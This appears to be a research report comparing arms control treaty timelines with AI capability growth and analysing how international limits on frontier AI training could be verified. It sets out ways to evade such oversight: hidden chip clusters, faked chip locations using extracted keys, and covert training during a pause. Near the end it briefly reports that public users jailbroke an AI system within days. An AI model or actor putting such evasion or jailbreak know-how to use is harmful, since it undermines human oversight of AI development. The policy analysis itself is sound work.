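Bennett argues that treaties usually follow a disaster or an urgent threat. That seems right for the 1963 test ban and the cluster munitions ban, but it does not explain how long talks take once they begin. New START did not follow a disaster, and its negotiators were working against START I's expiry date.

In four of the slower or more difficult negotiations, a powerful government changed its position, and agreement followed fairly soon.

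| Treaty | Change of position | Text agreed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Khrushchev accepts a ban without underground tests, 2 July 1963 | 25 July 1963 | 23 days |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union accepts a separate treaty, 30 March 1971 | 28 September 1971 | 6 months |
| INF Treaty | Gorbachev drops his condition on missile defence, 28 February 1987 | 8 December 1987 | 9 months |
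| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bush gives up the right to retaliate and a reserve stock, May 1991 | 3 September 1992 | 16 months |

Much of the negotiating time in these cases was therefore spent waiting for one government to decide that it wanted an agreement. Better relations between the superpowers helped with the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues say that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett considers trust helpful but not essential, because governments join treaties out of self-interest. The 1963 case favours Bennett's view, since Khrushchev agreed to a treaty while still expecting Western inspectors to spy.

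These short intervals can mislead because the decisive change is easy to identify only afterwards. Nobody in 1986 could have known when Gorbachev would drop his condition. The negotiators could also draw on years of earlier work, and a government that changed its mind about an AI treaty tomorrow would have much less.

### The fissile material treaty and other missing failures

All ten treaties have a finished text, so the table leaves out talks that failed or never started. The clearest example is the proposed treaty to stop producing fissile material for weapons. The General Assembly called for it in December 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate it in March 1995. Members had not settled whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, and the negotiating committee did not meet.

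The Conference set up a committee in August 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. The committee met for only a few weeks before the session ended, and members did not renew it. In May 2009 they agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for carrying out the programme and has opposed talks ever since. A ban on new production alone would leave Pakistan with a smaller stock than India's. Bennett says that both countries blocked the treaty because each thought it would favour the other, and that verification would have been extremely expensive.

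More than 31 years have passed since the mandate for a fissile material treaty, with almost no time spent negotiating. The ten treaties took a mean of about 2.7 years to negotiate. Adding the fissile material treaty as an eleventh case, counted from its mandate, would raise the mean to 5.4 years, and the mean would keep rising until the treaty was concluded. The median would hardly change, but neither figure accounts for the possibility that the treaty will never be concluded.

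The studies of negotiating time share this bias. Moser and Rose included only trade agreements that governments had signed. Bennett chose ten treaties to study closely partly because they had many ratifications, good compliance and clear benefits. Guest's averages also come from completed agreements. Lechner and Wüthrich tried to correct for this by first modelling which countries enter talks. They found that differences between countries' usual terms did not make talks longer, but did make countries less likely to start them. A sample of completed negotiations can therefore make disagreement seem less of an obstacle than it is, because the countries that disagree most are less likely to be included.

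Guest looked for data on the share of proposed agreements that governments conclude, but found none he thought good enough. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* could provide this data for arms control. Its dataset covers agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that reached those stages.

He dealt with part of the problem by separately estimating the chance of serious talks, which he put at about 40% if the surge of concern came and advocates pushed hard for an agreement. He thought it 60% likely that the United States and its allies would first agree among themselves on what they wanted, and 70% likely that serious talks with China would then follow. But his four-year forecast assumes that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. Talks can fail without one, as when the United States rejected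 the biological weapons protocol after six and a half years of negotiations, when the text was nearly complete.

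## Treaty durations measured against AI progress

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap between model generations shrank from 29 months to 13. Negotiators took a median of about 27 months to write the ten treaties, which is roughly one generation at the earlier pace and two at the later one.

That comparison understates the pace of AI progress, because companies improve their models a great deal between major version numbers. OpenAI issued at least five numbered updates between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* on 26 November that OpenAI had also released Astra 6.2, less than three months after the first Astra. The lead also passes between companies. Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous best score on a well-known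 measure in February 2026. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, was two months old.

### METR's time horizons

That measure is the time horizon, and most estimates of it come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. With *t* as the human time and *h* as the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

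p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The later figures are much less certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to show where it would fail. Even GPT-5's horizon depends on the task set, and METR's explanatory notes still use 2 hours and 17 minutes, from an earlier set.

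This uncertainty also affects the doubling time. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 140 days over the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time was about 170 days, and if it was 66 hours, about 107 days.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had introduced those tasks only 99 days earlier, partly to measure longer horizons.

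METR published further results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

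### Four months or seven?

Published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, mainly because they cover different years.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | About 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | METR (2026) |
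| Since 2023, enlarged set of tasks | 131 days | METR |
| Since 2024, enlarged set of tasks | 89 days | METR |

The three figures in days date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the 89-day figure in particular may be too short. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Many people now quote a doubling time of four months. Newsroom America attributes that figure to METR's original chart, but the original paper gave seven months.

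The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score, gives a similar answer. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces it, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Epoch's rate implies a doubling every 130 days and OpenAI's every 111 days. This only weakly confirms METR's results, because observers worked out the rule from the models METR had tested.

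Four months, or about 122 days, is therefore a reasonable central figure for recent years. The calculations below use 207 days, a little under seven months, for the long-run trend.

### Converting treaty time into doublings

Dividing a treaty's duration in days, *D*, by the doubling time in days, *d*, gives the number of doublings, *n* = *D*/*d*. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 1,567 days after it opened for signature. That is 7.6 doublings if the doubling time is 207 days, and 12.8 if it is 122 days.

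| Period | Days | Doublings at 207 days | At 122 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban, opening of the Moscow talks to entry into force | 87 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| INF Treaty, signature to first inspections | 206 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, opening for signature to entry into force | 1,080 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Guest's forecast for a US–China agreement | 1,461 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
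| Chemical Weapons Convention, opening for signature to entry into force | 1,567 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, British draft to entry into force | 2,085 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 23.4 |

The 1963 test ban took less time than one doubling of the AI time horizon at either of the main rates. If models had a 12-hour horizon when the talks opened, it would have grown to between 16 and 20 hours by the time the treaty took effect. Inspectors could probably cope with a change of that size. During the chemical weapons treaty's waiting time, the horizon would have grown about 190-fold at the slower rate and more than 7,000-fold at the faster one.

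The choice of start date matters even more when a treaty's duration is measured in AI progress rather than years, because each extra doubling time doubles the growth factor. Counting from Britain's working paper of August 1968 instead of the opening for signature raises the Biological Weapons Convention's total from 8.9 doublings to 19.9 at the 122-day rate, which makes the growth factor about 2,000 times larger.

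### Why these figures are not forecasts

A 12-hour horizon that grew 190-fold would correspond to tasks that take one person a little over a year of full-time work. If it grew 7,000-fold, the tasks would take about 44 years. Nobody could time people doing such tasks, and it is unclear what completing one would mean. The conversion expresses how long a treaty takes in units of recent AI progress, but it can't be used to predict what AI will be able to do when the treaty is finished.

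The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same for years. After an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. A four-year negotiation spans 12 doublings at the 122-day rate, but it would span 18 if the pace of AI progress doubled halfway through.

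That finding depends on Anthropic's own index and on models the company has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could instead show one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Experts also disagree about the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not responsible, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic had METR redact parts of the evidence, so outsiders cannot easily settle the argument.

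Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Developers could at first increase this training very quickly because they had done so little of it before. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power.

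Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, nobody can say that a treaty lasting twelve doublings would have to deal with twice as much change as one lasting six.

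#### Performance on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a computer can check the result, and the people METR times are new to the problem, as a freelancer would be. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's agents do the work of the company's own researchers. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

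By October 2026, OpenAI's agents did about as well on the company's own work as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks fourteen months earlier. The comparison is rough because researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is much larger at an 80% success rate. By his reading of the companies' data, agents reach that rate only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the published OpenAI figure upwards to allow for badly specified tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the 122-day rate, which is less time than most treaties need. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than would be expected from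 the benchmarks. If that continued, the gap would widen and the doublings in the table would greatly overstate the change in what AI can do at work.

People who use these trends to make predictions have erred in both directions. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In the original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, models could by now complete tasks several months long, and Naam calculates that this overestimates real work more than a hundredfold. Forecasts of one or two years can miss this badly, so a conversion covering the four or five years of a typical treaty deserves little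 trust as a prediction.

### Guest's four years against forecasts of AI

Guest's forecast allows a more direct comparison, because it gives a range of dates for an agreement that would limit AI itself. The ends of his 90% interval, two and eight years, are half and twice his central figure of four, which suggests a lognormal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Guest did not specify a distribution, so this is an assumption. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.421, and the chance of a signed agreement within *t* years is

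P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.421),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

If serious talks began in mid-December 2026, the chance of agreement would be about 1% by mid-2028 (about 1.55 years later), about 39% by mid-2030, and nearly 100% by 2050. These figures are slightly too low because they count from the start of talks, while Guest's four years include some months before talks begin. But they apply only if the talks happen and eventually succeed, and they cover only the time to signature.

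Whether 39% by mid-2030 is good or bad depends on what AI can do by then. Forecasters disagree by decades, and they are predicting different things. The AI 2027 scenario's dates are outdated because its authors have revised their forecasts. More recently, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor with no human help, less than a year away. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a median of three years, or early 2029, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

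Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, said in July 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038. By this he means AI capable of taking over the world or at least doubling the pace of science. The most distant date comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Its median for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition that required AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

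| Date | What may happen by then | Chance of a signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Full recursive self-improvement, by the extrapolation thezvi describes | Under 0.1% |
| March 2028 | An AI researcher, OpenAI's target | Under 0.5% |
| Early 2029 | AGI, the median in *METR Time Horizons* | About 7% |
| 2038 | Transformative AI, Ord's median | About 99% |
| 2050 | AGI on a demanding definition, the expert panel's median | Nearly 100% |

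The first date is an extrapolation, which shows what would follow if a trend continued. The second is a company's target, which is partly a way to attract staff and investors. Neither is a prediction in the usual sense. The last date may be too late, because the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The chances in the table are very small partly because Guest chose a narrow interval. Four of the ten treaties took less time to negotiate than the eighteen and a half months between mid-December 2026 and mid-2028: the 1963 test ban, New START and the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions. If the formula described arms control in general, such cases would be extremely rare. None of the four is a close parallel, though, because the first two built on years of earlier talks between the same governments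 and the other two went ahead without the major military powers. A first agreement between rivals on a new subject would most likely take longer, but a 1% chance of one by mid-2028 is probably too low.

Ord's forecast also has a wide spread around its median. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, so he gives transformative AI roughly a one in ten chance of arriving before mid-2029. If the early half of his forecast is also treated as lognormal, and the dates of an agreement and of transformative AI are assumed to be independent, the agreement would come first in about four cases out of five. With a median of early 2029 for AI, it would come first in fewer than half. Independence is doubtful, because rapid AI progress would probably frighten governments into negotiating faster, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the test ban. But replacing one serious AI forecast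 with another changes these odds more than any plausible adjustment to Guest's four years.

### What the measures say about weapons

Governments conclude arms control treaties because of what weapons can do, and time horizons measure that only indirectly. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so the trend is probably some evidence about computer attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about biology. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects because a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier. A person trying to make a pathogen also has to obtain materials and get delicate procedures to work, and a failed attempt can waste weeks.

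The developers have nevertheless become more worried about biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

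Companies make these classifications themselves, and a precautionary one shows only that a company could not prove its model safe. Experiments with people provide better evidence, but few exist. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or ordinary internet access. The tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was not significant.

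So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, whereas Anthropic's June 2026 warning was about well-resourced groups. The trial used models from mid-2025. The time horizon has probably doubled two to four times since then, but nobody knows how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work. The trial is good evidence that AI had not made biological weapons easy for beginners by the summer of 2025, but it does not show whether that is still true at the end of 2026.

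The speed objection is weaker if AI's software skills are improving much faster than its practical help with weapons, because a treaty on biological misuse would then have more time than the doubling figures suggest. But governments cannot rely on having that time, because one model with the right mix of knowledge and laboratory advice could raise the risk even if the trend stayed the same.

### Which treaty rules go out of date

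AI progress during a negotiation does the most damage to rules that specify a level of technology. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which applies the rules to any model trained with more than a stated number of calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. The agreement that Guest had in mind would also have used training compute as one sign of danger. A threshold is easy to write down and fairly easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a threshold fixed on the day the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature would have been about 20 times too high by the time that treaty took effect.

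Rules that refer to test scores may become outdated even faster. If negotiators had set inspections to begin at a time horizon well above 16 hours, METR's May 2026 warning would have meant they had no reliable way to measure it. The warning came 99 days after the tasks were introduced, only 12 days longer than the 1963 test ban took from start to finish.

Bans on a purpose last much longer. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both contain such a ban, and neither needed rewriting when scientists discovered new substances. A rule against using AI to design biological weapons would apply equally to GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. So would Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons, if the two countries made it binding. A duty to report serious AI incidents would also remain workable fairly well as new models appear, although governments might have to revise the definition of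 "serious".

A ban on a purpose works only against people who intend the harm, so it would not stop the accidents that Guest's agreement was meant to prevent. A rule against such accidents has to restrict which systems developers build, and it therefore needs some technical test of danger. Ord has suggested limiting how much AI may improve in a year instead of setting a fixed ceiling. According to thezvi, OpenAI has proposed measuring pace by how quickly new models get better at predicting text in the first stage of training. A limit on the rate of change would not become obsolete merely because models had improved during ratification, but governments would still have to agree on a measure that developers could not easily game.

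Another solution is to put the lasting prohibition in the treaty and the technical limits in an annex that the parties can update. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its schedules, but the Novichok additions came 27 months after the Salisbury attack, enough time for four to seven doublings at the two main rates. An annex for AI would need a much faster procedure, probably a technical body that could change the limits by majority vote. Governments would then have to accept that the body might tighten a limit over their objections, and the most powerful ones have usually refused to give up that kind of control.

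## How long verification of AI limits would take to build and how long it would hold

Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would have to check where the specialised chips are and what they are used for. Under the stricter proposals, they would also have to check what AI researchers are working on. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. To find out what the chips are used for without also learning a rival's secrets, they would need equipment that engineers are still developing.

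### Finding the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies own that many. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, says that states can verify some facts about this computing power now or in the near future, including how much there is, roughly where it is and how much of it goes into training.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The main obstacle is getting permission to enter. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

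A draft agreement from MIRI shows how much verifiers would have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

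Existing methods should find large data centres. Manufacturers have sales records, and satellites can detect the substations and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use a comparable amount of power, in case one has been secretly converted into a data centre.

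Small clusters leave much less evidence. The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sellers' records won't show where those chips are.

### Checking what the chips do

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, which engineers call inference. An agreement that allowed only inference would need a way to tell the two apart. Scher and Thiergart discuss several:

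- **Re-running work.** A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors repeat a sample of them to see whether the results match. If the register accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a banned run. The inspectors would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which would be very hard to create.
- **Limiting connections.** Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text. Inspectors could cap what each group of chips sends out, with small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.
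- **Attaching a secure processor.** A device beside each chip could record samples of its memory or control which other chips it connects to. Its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

A cap on connections might work by slowing training. If each group could send 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take almost 28 hours, and training normally needs a great many updates. But developers are getting better at training with little communication between sites, so a cap that is strict enough today may not be in a few years.

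Chips could also report their location by replying to signals from servers in known places, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

#### Research

Better algorithms make chip counts less useful, just as they make compute thresholds outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection.

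The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or would undermine verification. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services would help enforce this, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The draft argues that this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Restricting research needs no new equipment, but it is probably the least reliable part of the scheme, because a researcher's idea may leave nothing to inspect until someone uses it, whereas a chemical plant or a data centre is hard to hide.

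### How long the equipment would take to develop

Published estimates of how long verification would take to build range from one year to "a few" years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most of the other methods to need years of research. They based these estimates on earlier studies and conversations with experts, and call them rough. The estimated times run from the start of a serious effort, so the processor may be no closer to completion now than when they wrote two years ago.

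*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some of these agreements. Harack concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. He is much less hopeful about mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed checks face severe political obstacles.

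The shortest estimate comes from *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposal by the AI Futures Project. It says that technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, so he probably knows the work well but also has a reason to be optimistic.

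These are judgements about technology that nobody has yet assembled into a full system. They also leave out much of what took time in earlier treaties. The preparatory commission for the chemical weapons treaty spent over four years on procedures, staff and equipment, even though its inspectors used fairly ordinary instruments.

### Two timetables and what they take for granted

Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach their agreement:

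1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about important AI systems every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe while the limits hold.
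6. The world develops it.

The paper presents this path as hypothetical, not as a recommendation, and gives no dates. By December 2026 the two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, which roughly fits the second stage, but no exchange of data on chips or training runs.

The draft is much more precise about what happens once the agreement is in force. Authorities would register the biggest clusters first.

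| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time it needs to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most of the deadlines fall shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. But hidden clusters could work together, and if ten clusters of 100 chips trained a model jointly, they would reach the limit in about 12 days, almost three months before their deadline.

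The draft also assumes that before Day 1, governments have already been tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips, prepared buildings for chips that have to move, installed cameras and trained staff. It expects companies to have added security measures by then. The timetable therefore shows how fast a prepared inspectorate could act, but gives little indication of how long the preparation would take.

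*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out the group's Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause the most advanced development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Semafor reported early criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

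Plan A needs verification well before 2035. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries first declare their computing facilities and temporarily stop all new training runs, probably by allowing only inference, and then begin a long negotiation. If the verification equipment has to be ready at the start of 2029, serious work must begin almost immediately if it takes two years to build, or by early 2028 if it takes one. Either timeline leaves little room for delay, because superintelligence is only a year further off in the scenario.

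The plan also depends on finding nearly all the chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing ones, mainly through their size and power use or through customer records. That would leave 15,000 of every million untraced. Gathered in one place, 15,000 H100s would reach the November draft's limit in less than a day. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

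### Why an agreement might become harder to keep

Even if verification worked on the first day, it might have to improve throughout a pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a model of two rival countries.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year.

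The follower could cheat by secretly resuming development. It would advance partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which would account for 81% of its progress at first. As it closed the gap, it would have less left to copy, so it would take 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If it cheated later in the pause, it would have more chips for its own research and would catch up sooner. The initial gap would be the same, but the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond, a period Gan calls the response window.

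Inspectors have to work harder to deter cheating when the window is short. Suppose they would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in an open race, worth *R* to it. One that escapes detection gets *T*, and one that keeps to the agreement gets *C*. Cheating does not pay if

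C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T,

which gives

m ≥ (1/w) × ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

Gan sets *C* at 2.5, *R* at 1.0 and *T* at 3.2, in arbitrary units. The logarithm is then 0.383, and halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Each country also has to think the agreement is worth its cost. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month costs 27*m*, so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 discoveries a month.

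| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

In month 18.9, the window falls to 6.9 months, and the agreement starts to need more monitoring than either country will accept. Until then, both countries could prefer to keep the agreement, but they might still end up racing because a race is also a stable outcome.

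| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

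Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The model stops applying after month 31.8 because the example's 36-month pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. The figure does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

#### How seriously to take the dates

The calibration is illustrative, and Gan says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag has some support, since the MIRI draft also puts China about six months behind. But Gan says no evidence guides the numbers chosen for how much governments value survival and control of AI, and the cost of monitoring is also invented.

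Other reasonable assumptions change the result a great deal. The example assumes governments expect a 40% chance of catastrophe if both sides race, but the part of the model that simulates AI development gives a risk of 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating with such a dangerous race, so its threat to race would not deter cheating. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version with a 28% risk, avoiding the race would be worth less, so cooperation would be possible only until month 0.1.

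The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's paused systems is a serious gain in itself. In the example, a follower that cheated undetected for the whole 36 months would overtake those systems, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first. If all that mattered were reaching that stage first, the follower would have no reason to cheat.

Enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable would give inspectors only a 32% chance of catching the follower in time at the start of the pause. Governments that feared a catastrophe would probably want better odds. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for.

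The general argument is more convincing than the dates. Growing computing power would shorten the time to respond under many assumptions, and it would have five years to grow during a pause such as Plan A's. The equations also suggest that the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months if the two countries stopped adding chips during the pause, though this would be costly. The November draft would instead let countries make new chips and track them, and it acknowledges that keeping so many chips allows a country to break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

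### How the limits would end

Most proposals cover imposing limits on AI in much more detail than lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that stated that it would end once specified goals were met. Their provisions for ending mainly covered withdrawal, and some treaties had a fixed term.

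A fixed term is easy to verify, and it may help governments agree sooner, as it seems to have done in other negotiations. But the limits would expire on schedule whether or not AI had become safe to develop, and companies expecting this could spend the last months preparing to race.

Conditions based on safety would fit the purpose better, but they are hard to write. In a test Finke describes, paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have lifted its limits too early. Governments could instead leave the decision to a council of experts, but they might not want to give up that much control.

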